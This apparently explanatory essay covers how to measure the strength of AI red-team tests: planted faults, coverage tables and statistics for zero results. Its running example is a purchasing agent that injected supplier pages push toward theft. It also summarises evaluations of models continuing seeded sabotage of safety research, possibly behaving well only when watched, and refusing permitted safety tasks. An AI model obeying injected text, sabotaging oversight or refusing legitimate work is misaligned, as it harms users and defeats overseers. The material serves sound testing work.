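A test can get a high score because the planted faults are unusually obvious. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, studied this by training Llama 3.1 8B to give biased answers to medical questions. Some versions favored a diagnosis of rheumatoid arthritis for women, some chose aggressive treatment for young patients, and others chose low doses for Asian patients. An AI auditor saw ten of a model's answers, questioned the model for up to 15 turns and described the bias it suspected. A judge scored the description from 1 to 5.

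Wang and colleagues tested the auditor on 163 models in which a bias had clearly taken hold, and measured how often each model stated the bias in its written reasoning when it gave a biased answer. The auditor tended to score better on models that stated the bias more often, with a rank correlation of 0.79 (1 would mean that the two rankings matched perfectly). Some of this may reflect differences between the three biases, since the auditor found the race bias more easily than the age bias. But a tester who plants faults that a model states openly should expect the result to overstate how well the test finds natural faults. If a planted copy of Harbor writes that it will update the account because of an instruction on the page, a judge that reads its reasoning will almost certainly notice the fault, but a natural fault may come with no such remark.

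Planting a fault can also damage the model. Ordinary fine-tuning on biased answers considerably reduced the medical models' accuracy on other medical questions. Training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers did much less harm. Wang and colleagues also recommend blending the planted model's weights with the original model's. In one model with the age bias, adding more of the original weights raised medical accuracy from 82% to 97% of the original level. The bias stayed strong until the planted model's share of the blend fell to 60%.

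In an agent, this kind of damage would reproduce the problem that the planted fault is meant to help study. A copy of Harbor that could no longer use the payments system would complete no thefts, and the testers might wrongly blame the test for missing the fault. They should give every copy with a planted fault the manager's open request and check that its competence rate matches the original's.

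### Deciding when a test has detected a fault

Most programs give the same output every time, so one different result is enough to detect a planted fault. An AI model's behavior varies between runs, and chance can also change the outcome of training. In *Hierarchical Fault Detection and Diagnosis for Transformer Architectures*, Jahan, Rajput and colleagues (2026) planted faults in the components of small language models. To account for chance, they paired each faulty training run with a clean one that used the same random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of training. They repeated this with five seeds.

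They then applied a sign-flip test to the five paired differences. If a planted fault had no effect, each difference would be equally likely to go in either direction, so all five would point toward worse behavior only 1 time in 32, or about 3%. DeepCrime, an earlier tool, also requires the difference to be large enough to matter, which prevents testers from counting a tiny but consistent change as a real fault.

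Before looking at behavior, Jahan and colleagues checked that the planted change was really in the model. A bug they found in a Hugging Face software library shows why this check is necessary. Fine-tuning updated parts of a model that the model no longer used, so its behavior did not change, even though training finished without errors and the progress measure looked normal. Testers who tried to plant a fault this way would unknowingly test an unmodified model and blame the test for finding nothing wrong.

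The strength of the planted fault matters too. Almost any test will expose an extreme fault, so Jahan and colleagues planted many of theirs at low, medium and high strength. Harbor's developer could plant a tendency to obey hidden text on every page, half the pages or one page in twenty, and see how rare the fault must be before the test starts to miss it.

Statistical rules protect testers from chance results, but not from a faulty setup. *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* (Otterson, 2026) used mutation testing to compare how well AI models write software tests. An early analysis found a difference between two models with a p-value of 9.5 × 10⁻⁶⁶, so chance could not explain it. The cause was a limit on output length, which had cut off the wordier model's answers without anyone noticing. Similarly, a planted copy of Harbor could write more than the original and run out of space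 before it reaches the payments system.

### Ten planted faults in Harbor

Harbor already acts on 44% of the hidden texts it reads, so before planting any faults, its developer trains a version that doesn't act on them. The developer does the same with a stronger model that can use the payments system well. It then makes ten copies of each of these two models and plants one fault in each copy, a tendency to obey one kind of hidden instruction.

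The testers have 180 attack pages, 20 for each of nine kinds of instruction. The two models without planted faults act on none of them. The testers decide in advance to count a fault as detected if the copy with that fault gives way on at least 6 of the 20 relevant pages. A copy gives way if it achieves the attacker's goal under outcome scoring, or starts on it under early-stage scoring. If the copy were no different from its fault-free original, six such cases between the two models would all come from the copy only about 1% of the time.

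| Planted faults | Strong model, outcome | Strong model, early stage | Harbor, outcome | Harbor, early stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 copy that raises the quantity in an order | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 copies that do harder tasks, such as changing an account number | 7 | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| 1 copy that obeys text in PDF price lists | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 copy that deletes suppliers' records | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
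| Detected, of 10 | 9 | 9 | 1 | 8 |

The strong model usually finishes what it starts, so both ways of scoring give the same result. Harbor can raise the quantity in an order, which is part of its daily work, but it nearly always fails at the seven harder tasks. For example, the copy that changes account numbers starts a theft on 18 of its 20 pages. At a competence rate of 2%, it should complete about 0.4 thefts, and the rule requires six.

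Early-stage scoring still misses some planted faults. Harbor can't open PDF price lists, so the copy that obeys text in them never encounters an instruction to engage with, and its fault stays hidden. In both models, the test also misses the copy that deletes suppliers' records, because none of the 180 pages contains a request for a deletion. A more capable model or better scoring won't close this gap in the attacks.

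If the testers had planted the faults only in the strong model, they would have reported a 90% detection rate. Harbor's true rate, scored by outcome, is 10%. A detection rate depends on the system as well as the test, so the models with planted faults need to be about as capable as the system the testers want to judge. If the testers treated the seven unfinished faults as equivalent mutants and excluded them, Harbor's outcome score would rise from 1 in 10 to 1 in 3 without any improvement in the test.

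Planting ten faults gives only a rough estimate of the test's detection rate. Eight detections out of ten are compatible with a true rate from 44% to 97%, even if the ten are a random sample of the faults the testers care about. They probably aren't a random sample, because people tend to plant faults they have already thought of.

Testers can use the faults that escape detection to decide where to add attacks. Otterson gave an AI model a list of surviving mutants and asked it to write tests for them, and the new tests killed 78% of the survivors on average. Harbor's testers could add pages containing requests to delete a supplier's record. But once they have written attacks to catch a particular planted fault, catching it no longer shows how well the test finds faults they didn't anticipate. They would need new planted faults to measure the improved test.

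### Clean results with and without a control

Two studies from 2026 show how a positive control can support a negative finding. *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) examines activation steering, which changes a model's behavior by adding a vector to its internal activity. Its audit compares the vector with several kinds of random ones to test whether the change comes from the intended concept. A vector meant to make the model Qwen3-14B less eager to agree with its users failed the audit. This could mean that the vector's effect wasn't specific enough, or that the audit was too strict for any vector to pass.

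Luo and colleagues therefore ran the audit on a vector that makes a model continue English text in French, and the vector passed in two models. They disclose that they ran this control after the main audit, but they report it first because the negative result can't be interpreted without it. The control shows that an obvious effect can pass, though a subtler one might still fail. The researchers note that they hadn't measured how often one part of the audit misses real effects, and the anti-sycophancy vector failed that part in every comparison.

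One theory of why narrow training on bad advice makes models broadly misbehave predicts that a model can change in a certain direction with almost no loss of performance. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) tested this prediction by measuring how steeply performance worsens as the model changes in a given direction. The method summarizes this as an exponent, which is 2 for an ordinary direction and higher for an unusually flat one. Every direction measured had an exponent of about 2, but a method that always returned 2 would have given the same result. Nadaf therefore also tried the method on artificial cases with known exponents of 2 and 4. It returned 2.00 and 4.00, which makes the absence of a flat direction much more believable.

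In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), the UK AI Security Institute placed four models in simulated jobs as research assistants at an AI company and gave them chances to undermine safety research. An AI grader flagged a small share of the conversations as possible sabotage. People reviewed some of these and judged all the ones they reviewed to be false alarms, so the study confirmed no sabotage. The researchers say they might have missed a model that was inclined to sabotage, since it might act only when it was confident of getting away with it. They also say the grader was hard to adjust without a confirmed case of sabotage to test it on.

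Two of the models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a preview of Claude Opus 4.5, also refused many of the safety research tasks. A model that refuses a task has little chance to secretly sabotage it, so the scenarios tested these two models less thoroughly than the number of scenarios suggests.

UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* describes a later round that used 297 scenarios and four newer Claude models. This round again found no spontaneous sabotage, and the two newest models hardly ever refused. The institute also added a test in which one model writes the beginning of a sabotage attempt and the model under test takes over. Claude Mythos Preview continued the sabotage in 7% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4%, Opus 4.6 in 3% and Opus 4.7 in none.

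This gives the evaluators real examples of sabotage to check whether their graders recognize it. It doesn't show whether the original scenarios would lead a model with a hidden inclination to sabotage to do so on its own. All the models could reliably tell the scenarios from real use when UK AISI asked them to, so such a model might behave well during the test. A fuller control would be a model trained to sabotage safety research only when it believes nobody is checking. If that model sabotaged the research in the 297 scenarios and was caught, the zero results for the other models would be much stronger evidence.

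### Whether planted faults resemble natural ones

A detection rate for planted faults is useful only if the test would do about as well on faults that nobody planted. Software researchers can check this because they have records of real faults that programmers found and fixed. In *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014) collected 357 real faults from five Java programs and made 230,000 mutants, which are copies of a program with a small planted fault. For each real fault, they compared the test suite from before its discovery with the same suite plus a test that exposes it. If the improved suite also caught more mutants, at least one mutant resembled the real fault closely enough for the same test to catch both.

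This was true of 73% of the real faults. Another 10% would have needed better or new kinds of mutants. In one of these cases, a programmer had searched for the first dot in a name instead of the last, and the mutation tool had no rule for swapping two such similar commands. For the remaining 17%, the researchers found no obvious kind of small change that would have helped. Even so, a test suite's mutation score was a better predictor of whether it would catch a real fault than the share of the program's statements it ran.

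*How Closely are Common Mutation Operators Coupled to Real Faults* examined 32,002 mutants and 144 real faults, and found that only 9.92% of the mutants were strongly coupled to a real fault. The two results are compatible, because a large and varied set of mutants can include a match for most real faults even if few of the mutants match any. But a handful of planted faults may easily include no match. Planted faults can also be too hard to find. Andrews (2005) found that mutants resembled real faults, but that faults planted by hand seemed harder to detect than real ones.

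AI models with planted faults could also be misleading in either direction. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that narrow training changes a small and recognizable part of a model, which may make a planted fault easier to find than one that arose gradually. But a model trained to hide its fault, as in AuditBench, may be harder to catch than one whose fault arose by accident. Nobody knows which kind of training produces faults most like those of future models, so Sheshadri and colleagues recommend trying auditing tools on models trained in many different ways.

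A planted fault that the test misses is more informative than one it catches. If the model plainly shows the fault and the test still misses it, the test has a gap, whether or not natural faults look the same. But the test may catch a planted fault because of something peculiar to planted faults.

Harbor's testers can compare the planted copies with the 120 runs in which the original Harbor started on the attacker's task. They can check whether the copies turn to the payments system at a similar point and give similar explanations. If the copies write that they are following the page's instructions and the original Harbor rarely does, the score of 8 out of 10 is probably too high.

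## Checking what the attacks covered

None of the Harbor testers' 180 attack pages contained a request to delete anything. The testers discovered this only because the developer had planted a fault that deletes suppliers' records. They would have found the gap earlier and with less effort if they had listed everything the attacks ought to try. Software testers have worked from such lists for decades, and they measure coverage, the share of the list that their tests have exercised.

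### Coverage criteria in software

A coverage criterion is a requirement for what the tests of a program must exercise. *Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy* (Zhu, Hall and May, 1997) describes using one either as a stopping rule, for deciding whether testers have done enough, or as a measurement between 0 and 1. A team that stops testing once its tests have run 80% of the code is using the measurement as a stopping rule.

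| Criterion | What the tests must exercise |
|---|---|
| Statement coverage | Every statement in the program |
| Branch coverage | Every outcome of every decision, such as both "true" and "false" for each "if" |
| Path coverage | Every possible path from the program's start to its end |

Full branch coverage guarantees full statement coverage, but the reverse isn't true. Path coverage is even stricter. A program with a loop can have infinitely many paths, so testers may never be able to cover them all.

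Tests can meet all these criteria and still miss the fault in the delivery-charge function from the previous section, which adds 2 for express delivery instead of doubling the charge. An express order of 200 runs every statement, and adding a standard order of 50 covers every branch. Neither exposes the fault, because delivery is free anyway for orders over 100 and the standard order never runs the faulty line. Path coverage also requires an express order of 50, but if its base charge is 2, the result is still correct, since 2 × 2 and 2 + 2 are both 4.

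In the 1970s, Goodenough and Gerhart looked for test criteria so thorough that a program that passed would have no errors. Zhu and colleagues recount that researchers soon recognized that no computable criterion could meet this standard and turned to workable approximations. These measure which parts of a program the tests ran, even if nobody checked the results properly. Otterson warns that a test suite can cover all the code and catch almost nothing, and that AI models asked to write tests tend to try easy cases and check the results weakly.

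### Requirements that no test can meet

An infeasible requirement is one that no input can exercise. If a programmer writes a line that runs only when an order is both over 100 and under 50, no test can reach it, and full statement coverage is impossible. Testers can exclude such lines and measure coverage of only the feasible requirements.

But no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether a given line is unreachable. When no test runs a line, the testers may not know whether the line is unreachable or their tests are too weak. Harbor's testers have a similar problem, because failing to get Harbor to show an ability doesn't prove that Harbor lacks it.

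### Does high coverage mean good tests?

Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, examined whether coverage predicts how many faults a test suite catches. They took five Java programs, the largest with 724,000 lines of code, and drew 31,000 random suites from the tests the programs' developers had written. For each program, they drew 1,000 suites of 3 tests, 1,000 of 10, and so on, up to suites of 3,000 tests where the program had enough. They then compared each suite's coverage with its mutation score, the share of planted faults it detected.

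When suites of all sizes were mixed together, the two measures gave similar rankings, with a rank correlation (Kendall's tau, where 1 means identical rankings) between 0.81 and 0.95 for statement coverage. But a larger suite tends to run more code and catch more faults, so size could explain much of this agreement. When Inozemtseva and Holmes compared only suites of equal size, the correlation always fell. It dropped from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85 for the program Apache POI, and to almost zero for another program, Joda Time. Stricter coverage criteria did no better than statement coverage.

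The researchers also calculated the correlation using only the planted faults in code that a suite had run. For the database program HSQLDB, it was then −0.35, even with suites of all sizes mixed, meaning that suites that ran more of the program's code tended to catch a smaller share of the faults there. Inozemtseva and Holmes concluded that low coverage can reveal an inadequate suite, but that high coverage doesn't show that a suite is effective.

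Groce, Alipour and Gopinath object in *Coverage and Its Discontents* (2014) that studies of this kind use planted faults instead of real ones. A mutation tool spreads its faults evenly, with at least one in most statements, so a suite that runs more statements almost automatically has more faults to catch. Real faults may be distributed quite differently, and their link to coverage could be weaker. The objection applies equally to evidence in favor of coverage, such as a study of 250 Java projects by Gopinath and others that found a strong correlation between coverage and catching planted faults.

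Groce and colleagues would be satisfied with a fairly modest correlation between coverage and fault-finding. If the correlation is 0.3, the suite with higher coverage is about twice as likely to be better at finding faults than the other suite as it is to be worse. By that standard, even the lowest figure for Apache POI is useful. They also point out that testers can measure coverage when every test passes. That is when it is hardest to tell weak tests from good software, and a red team with no successful attacks is in the same position.

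Holmes later co-wrote a reply to the 2014 study. The reply, *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size* (Chen, Gopinath and colleagues, 2020), argues that comparing random test suites of equal size is misleading. Developers write tests to exercise particular things, and the number of tests follows from that. Coverage also rises with suite size, so holding size fixed leaves less for coverage to explain.

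Chen and colleagues instead built suites from developers' tests for 231 real faults, adding a test only if it raised coverage. On average, these suites were more likely to expose the fault than random suites of the same size. Once no remaining test could raise coverage, adding tests that caught more planted faults worked best.

The two studies are compatible because they address different questions. Choosing tests to fill gaps in coverage works better than choosing them at random, but of two existing suites of the same size, the one with higher coverage may not be much better. Harbor's testers can use coverage to decide which attacks to write next, but a high figure doesn't prove that their attacks are good.

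### A coverage table for Harbor

A red team has to build its list of what to test from the system's surroundings, because a tool can't list an AI model's tendencies the way it can list a program's statements by reading the code. The team needs to know what an attacker might want and the routes by which the attacker's text could reach the agent. Each pairing of a goal with a route is one cell in a table, and the attack in each cell requires the agent to have certain abilities. For example, using a PDF price list to change an account number requires Harbor to be able to open the PDF and edit the supplier's record.

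Harbor's testers list 10 goals and 12 routes, which gives a grid of 120 cells. Six of the goals, such as raising the quantity in an order, use actions that Harbor performs every day. The other four, such as changing an account number or deleting a supplier, require it to edit a supplier's record, which it can rarely do. Harbor can read the text on 10 of the routes, including product descriptions and customer reviews. It can't open the other two, PDF price lists and PDF catalogs.

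Twelve attacks could use every goal and every route at least once, but they would fill only 10% of the cells. A weakness may appear in only one combination of goal and route. For example, Harbor might ignore an instruction to order extra stock when it appears in a review but obey it in a product description.

The testers attack 90 of the cells. They then use Harbor's results on open requests to mark the cells where it lacked a necessary ability.

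| Missing ability | Cells | Attacked | Attacked but blocked | Tested resistance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Editing supplier records | 40 | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Opening PDFs | 12 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Both | 8 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Total | 120 | 90 | 40 | 50 |

The testers attacked 75% of the cells but tested resistance in only 42%. A report that gave only the 75% figure would be accurate, but most readers would think resistance had been tested in 75% of the cells.

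The 40 blocked cells resemble infeasible requirements, since no attack could have succeeded in them except by a fluke. But unlike an unreachable line of code, which stays unreachable until someone changes the program, a blocked cell can open without any change to the attacks or the payments system. A new model, a longer time limit or a plug-in that reads PDFs might open it. Testers should therefore record a blocked cell as "untested for resistance" and name the missing ability, because nobody will know to return to a cell recorded as "passed".

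Testers need a rule for when a cell counts as blocked, because abilities are rarely all or nothing. Harbor completed 2% of the manager's requests to change an account number. If it obeyed all 20 attacks in a cell and had a 2% chance of completing each, it would complete none of them about two times in three. The testers should set the minimum competence rate before they see the attack results, so that they can't reclassify an awkward result as "untested".

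A record of engagement can provide some of the evidence missing from a blocked cell. Harbor's 120 unfinished attempts to change an account number are direct evidence of poor resistance, and the testers should note them in the cell. Runs without engagement are harder to interpret, because an agent may not attempt a task it can't see how to do. Engagement provides no evidence in the ten blocked cells that involve PDFs, because Harbor never sees the text.

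### Which cells a new ability opens

The testers could measure coverage of the feasible cells only, as software testers do. They would then have tested resistance in 50 of 60 cells, or 83%. This measure makes high coverage easier to reach for a weak agent, because the fewer things it can do, the fewer cells the testers have to fill.

| Ability that arrives | Cells that open | Attacked while blocked | Share of open cells with a test of resistance |
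|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 50 of 60 (83%) |
| Editing supplier records | 40 | 30 | 50 of 100 (50%) |
| Opening PDFs | 12 | 6 | 50 of 72 (69%) |
| Both | 60 | 40 | 50 of 120 (42%) |

If the next version can edit supplier records, coverage of the feasible cells falls from 83% to 50%, because 40 more cells become feasible. The testers already have attacks for 30 of these and only need to run them again. They still have to write attacks for the other ten, which are deletions. The two abilities open 52 cells when counted separately, but 60 if the system gains both, because eight cells need both. The 50% figure assumes that the 50 earlier results still hold for the new version, which they may not if the developer has retrained it.

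Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *EAST*, built a similar table for simulated robot arms. They planted eight kinds of fault, such as a delayed movement or an instruction with two objects swapped, in six tasks, each performed by two control models. That makes 96 combinations, but only 74 were possible. Ten of the others involved a handover between two arms in tasks that had no handover. The remaining 12 would have altered the written instructions for ACT, a model that doesn't take any.

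ACT can't follow a misleading instruction because it has no language input, which rules out 12 combinations. These would become possible if its developers added one. Tian and colleagues got valid evidence for 63 of the 74 possible combinations, or 85%. If the 12 impossible ones were counted too, the figure would be 63 of 86, or 73%.

In one experiment with 1,600 planted faults, the researchers counted ordinary failures separately from safe behavior. The robot broke a safety rule in 699 runs, met the dangerous situation without breaking one in 531, and simply failed at its task in the other 370. Counting every run without a violation as safe would have raised the share of safe runs from 33% to 56%.

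The study gives further reason to doubt coverage as a way to grade tests. In each of five rounds, the EAST method aimed tests at all 74 combinations, while a method that chose valid tests at random reached between 59 and 63. But over the five rounds, the random method exposed 39 distinct patterns of safety failure, compared with 27 for EAST.

### Where the list comes from

Coverage is the share of a list that the testers tried, so it doesn't account for anything the list leaves out. The attack goals for Harbor are easier to list than the routes, because the payments system's documentation names every action it allows. To list the routes, the testers have to trace everything Harbor reads and work out who could have written it. They can add routes from published attacks and past incidents, or use an automated attacker such as MUZZLE.

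Each of these sources has gaps. Tian and colleagues drew their list of faults from 107 reports of hazards and failures in 15 papers, and two experts checked the sorting. Each fault can be traced to its source, but the list couldn't include a danger that nobody had published. A trace of Harbor's inputs can miss indirect routes. If Harbor saves notes about suppliers and reads them a week later, an attacker's sentence copied into the notes will reach it through what looks like its own work.

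Attackers can also combine routes. The attack on the Comet browser began with a Reddit comment and then took a login password from the user's email. Harbor's 12 routes make 66 pairs, which would add 660 cells to the table for ten goals. The testers can't fill them all, so they have to choose the pairs that look most dangerous and should say that they left out the rest.

A second team can help estimate how many routes the first team missed. Suppose it lists Harbor's routes without seeing the first list and finds ten, eight of which are among the original 12. Since the first team found eight of the second team's ten, it may have found about 80% of all routes. That suggests a total of 15, of which the two teams together have found 14. Wildlife researchers estimate the size of animal populations in the same way. For routes, the estimate is probably too low, because both teams are likely to think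 of the obvious ones and overlook the same strange ones.

Adding a newly discovered route to the table creates ten cells, and the share that tested resistance falls from 42% to 38%, even though the attacks are no worse than before. The old figure was too high because the list of routes was incomplete, so a coverage figure means little without the list. Any argument that a system can't cause harm has the same weakness, because it assumes that someone has thought of every way the harm could happen.

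### Benchmark prompts and real prompts

A filled cell also doesn't show that the attacks in it resemble those the system will face in use. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) compared AdvBench and HarmBench, two widely used sets of harmful prompts for testing chatbots, with 9,089 real user queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The comparison used one measure based on the words in each prompt and another based on a neural network's representation of its meaning.

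| Prompts compared | Similarity by words | Similarity by meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark prompts with each other | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| Benchmark prompts with real queries | 0.057 | 0.055 |

The benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real queries. Without some reason to think the two sets are alike, a perfect score on the test prompts doesn't establish any upper limit on harm in real use, because a model could fail mainly on prompts that are common in use and almost absent from the test.

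Kaur notes that the comparison doesn't show that the benchmarks are poor tests of attacks. LMSYS-Chat-1M is a sample of ordinary use, and most ordinary users aren't attacking anything, so a collection of requests for harmful help should look different. The benchmarks could be very different from ordinary use and still be close to what real attackers send, as their designers intend. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could show whether they are, and considers building one more urgent than enlarging the existing benchmarks.

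The same caution applies to Harbor. A random sample of supplier pages would show the testers where outsiders can write and what normal text looks like, which would help them check their list of routes, but it would contain few attacks, if any. The company could start its own collection by saving every suspicious instruction that Harbor encounters at the purchasing desk, but it would miss the attacks that nobody noticed.

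## Working out how much evidence a count of zero carries

None of the 300 attacks in Harbor's second test changed an account number. This is fairly good evidence that thefts are rare when attackers use pages like these, but hardly any evidence that Harbor resists such attacks. Testers can calculate how strongly the count of zero supports each conclusion.

### The rule of three

If each attack independently succeeds with probability p, all n attacks fail with probability (1 − p)^n. For 300 attacks and a p of 1%, this is about 5%. If Harbor's true rate were above 1%, the test would have produced at least one theft more than 95% of the time, so the testers can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%.

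For other numbers of attacks, n, the limit is close to 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this "rule of three" for n above 30 to surgeons reporting operations with no deaths or complications.

The result is an upper limit, not an estimate. Harbor's expected rate of about eight thefts per 1,000 pages is just under the limit, but another agent with the same record could have a true rate of zero. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that cautious upper limits can backfire when people use them in later calculations. For example, an agent with no thefts in 100 attacks has a limit of 3%, while an agent with one theft in 1,000 has a limit of about 0.5%. A company that chose the agent with the lower limit would be favoring the one with the larger test, which may not be the safer agent.

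The limit also applies only to this version of Harbor and to attacks like the 300 in the test. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises asking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm in a study before interpreting a count of zero. If Harbor's judge missed half of all thefts, the limit would double to 2%.

A low success rate per attack can still allow a theft when there are many attacks. At a rate of 1%, an attacker who plants 100 pages has a 63% chance of at least one success. The risk grows faster if the agent keeps its progress after a failure. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) calculated this for a four-step task, using a 2024 evaluation in which two Gemini models each failed all ten runs at every step, starting each run from a prepared state. If every failure sends a model back to the beginning,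 it can make at least 169 attempts at single steps before its chance of finishing the whole task might exceed 1%, at 97.5% confidence. If it keeps the steps it has completed, it can make only 10.

For Harbor, if the payments system saves a half-finished change as a draft instead of discarding it, a later attack could finish what an earlier one began, and the 300 separate failures would understate the risk.

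### Power and likelihood ratios

If one theft counts as detection, a test's statistical power (its chance of detecting an existing fault) is 1 − (1 − p)^n, where p is the success rate per attack and n is the number of attacks. With 300 attacks, the power is 95% for a success rate of 1%, 26% for 0.1% and 3% for 0.01%.

High power to detect a 1% rate helps the testers put a limit on the rate. To judge whether Harbor is vulnerable or robust, they also need to know how often a robust system would have passed. The likelihood ratio combines the two:

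likelihood ratio = P(result if the system is vulnerable) ÷ P(result if it is robust)

Multiplying the odds that the system is vulnerable by this ratio gives the new odds. If the odds were even and the ratio is 0.1, they become one to ten. A ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged, however large the test was. Doctors use the same calculation for a negative diagnostic test. *Sense and sensibility*, a study of statistical methods for spotting changes over time, treats a ratio below 0.1 as strong evidence against the condition being tested for.

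Evidence is often easier to express in bits. One bit changes the odds by a factor of two, two bits by a factor of four, and 3.3 bits by a factor of ten. Bits from independent attacks can be added together.

### Kaur's evidence calculation

Kaur applies likelihood ratios to red-team results. Let q1 be the probability that a test procedure elicits harm from an unsafe system, and q0 the probability that it elicits harm from a safe one. If n independent attempts all fail, then

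likelihood ratio = [(1 − q1) ÷ (1 − q0)]^n

evidence per failed attempt = |log2[(1 − q1) ÷ (1 − q0)]| bits

The table applies this to some of Kaur's invented examples.

| Procedure | q1 (unsafe system) | q0 (safe system) | Bits per failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt from a fixed benchmark | 0.1% | 0.05% | 0.0007 |
| One attack campaign that separates the systems well | 90% | 10% | 3.17 |
| One attack campaign that usually beats both systems | 90% | 85% | 0.58 |
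| One attack campaign that beats both equally often | 90% | 90% | 0 |

The last three procedures have the same attack success rate against an unsafe system, but their failures provide very different amounts of evidence. A failure is informative only to the extent that the procedure would have succeeded more often against an unsafe system (q1) than against an acceptable one (q0). Testers can measure q1 with a positive control. Measuring q0 is harder because it requires a system that they already know is acceptable.

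#### The audit of eight test suites

Kaur also calculated how much eight public test suites could establish given the number of prompts in each, assuming that an unsafe model gives a harmful answer to 1% of prompts and a safer one to 0.5%. The table covers four of the suites, and its last column is calculated from the number of prompts.

| Suite | Prompts | Power to detect the drop from 1% to 0.5% | Chance that a model with a harm rate of 0.1% gets a clean result |
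|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | 14.9% | 78% |
| HarmBench | 400 | 18.7% | 67% |
| AdvBench | 520 | 22.6% | 59% |
| SafetyBench | 2,100 | 59.3% | 12% |

None of the eight suites has 80% power to compare two models, which would take about 3,700 prompts per model. But seven are large enough to put an upper limit of 1% on a single model's harm rate after zero harmful responses, because that takes only 299 prompts.

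These figures depend on each suite's size and on assumed harm rates, so they don't rank the suites by quality. XSTest's 250 safe prompts measure whether a model refuses too much, and SafetyBench is a multiple-choice test of knowledge. Kaur includes both because developers cite all eight suites to support similar claims.

Kaur argues that a clean result can be stronger evidence than one observed failure. If an unsafe model is assumed to answer 1% of prompts harmfully, a clean result on 520 prompts carries 3.8 bits of evidence and a single harmful answer carries 2.8. Both count in the model's favor, because an unsafe model would have given about five harmful answers. Kaur notes that a single harmful answer counts against the model only when the assumed unsafe rate is below about 0.27%. Between 0.13% and that threshold, a clean result is still the stronger evidence of the two.

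#### Harms too rare for a benchmark

A clean result is weaker evidence of safety when the harm is rarer, because even an unsafe system would usually pass. Kaur takes 100,000 independent prompts as the most that anyone could feasibly run. If the unsafe harm rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000, finding no harm in all 100,000 prompts can't halve the odds that the model has that rate rather than half of it. Kaur concludes that developers need other kinds of evidence for such harms.

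The boundary depends on how much evidence the decision requires, which Kaur sets by comparing how bad the two possible mistakes would be. If deploying an unsafe system would be 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the odds start out even, the likelihood ratio has to be 0.01 or lower. The boundary then rises to about 9 in 100,000.

The calculation also assumes that testers only count harmful outputs. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) proposes estimating small probabilities with fewer samples by altering a model's internal activity and applying statistical methods for rare events. For many of the prompts in the study, repeated sampling eventually produced a harmful answer, so a test that sampled each prompt once would usually have missed it.

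### Testing the claim that an ability is absent

The same reasoning applies to a claim that Harbor can't edit supplier records. In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, a paper at the ICML 2026 machine-learning conference, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi treat such claims as statistical tests. The evaluator chooses a threshold success rate in advance, then tests whether the number of successes is low enough to conclude that the true rate is below that threshold. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied this method to published evaluations and found that several widely cited reports of absent capabilities had too little statistical power for the thresholds implied by the accompanying policy claims.

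Harbor completed 2 of the manager's 100 requests. At the usual 5% error level, the testers can conclude that its true competence rate is below about 6.2%, but not that it is below 5%, because at a rate of 5% Harbor would complete two or fewer requests about 12% of the time. To conclude that the rate is below 1%, they would need 299 requests with no successes.

Testing many abilities requires more trials, because each test is another chance to wrongly declare an ability absent. One standard correction, which Bukkapatnam and Karuturi include, divides the permitted error rate equally among the tests. With ten abilities and an overall error rate of 5%, each test is allowed 0.5%, and the number of failures needed to put each ability's success rate below 1% rises from 299 to 528.

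Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also describe a sequential test, in which the evaluator updates the likelihood ratio after every trial and stops once the ratio crosses one of two preset limits. When the ability is absent, this test takes up to 40% fewer trials on average than a fixed-size test with the same error rates.

Ordinary statistical formulas don't apply when testers stop early without such a rule, or when they choose their next cases based on the results so far. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues point out in *Adaptive Auditing of AI Systems with Anytime-Valid Guarantees* (2026) that auditors often choose cases and decide when to stop this way, and that such audits typically cover only 10 to 50 cases. If Harbor's testers dropped each type of attack as soon as it looked unpromising, they couldn't use the rule of three on the attacks that remained.

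### Adding competence to the calculation

In Kaur's formula, q1 and q0 are the overall rates at which a procedure elicits harm. For an agent like Harbor, each is the product of an engagement rate and a competence rate. If the agent engages at rate h after reading the planted text and has competence rate c, an attack that reaches it succeeds with probability h × c.

Now compare a vulnerable system that starts half of the attackers' tasks (h = 0.5) with a robust one that starts one in twenty (h = 0.05). If both have the same competence, then

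q1 = 0.5c and q0 = 0.05c

evidence per failed attack = log2[(1 − 0.05c) ÷ (1 − 0.5c)] bits

When c is small, this is roughly 0.65c, so the evidence shrinks in proportion to the agent's competence. As c approaches zero, q1 and q0 do too, so the likelihood ratio approaches 1 and a failed attack carries no evidence about resistance.

| Competence (c) | Success rate, vulnerable system | Success rate, robust system | Bits per failed attack | Bits from 300 failed attacks | Failed attacks needed to change the odds tenfold |
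|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 45% | 4.5% | 0.80 | 239 | 5 |
| 60% | 30% | 3% | 0.47 | 141 | 8 |
| 2% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.013 | 3.9 | 255 |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 0.005% | 0.0006 | 0.2 | 5,116 |

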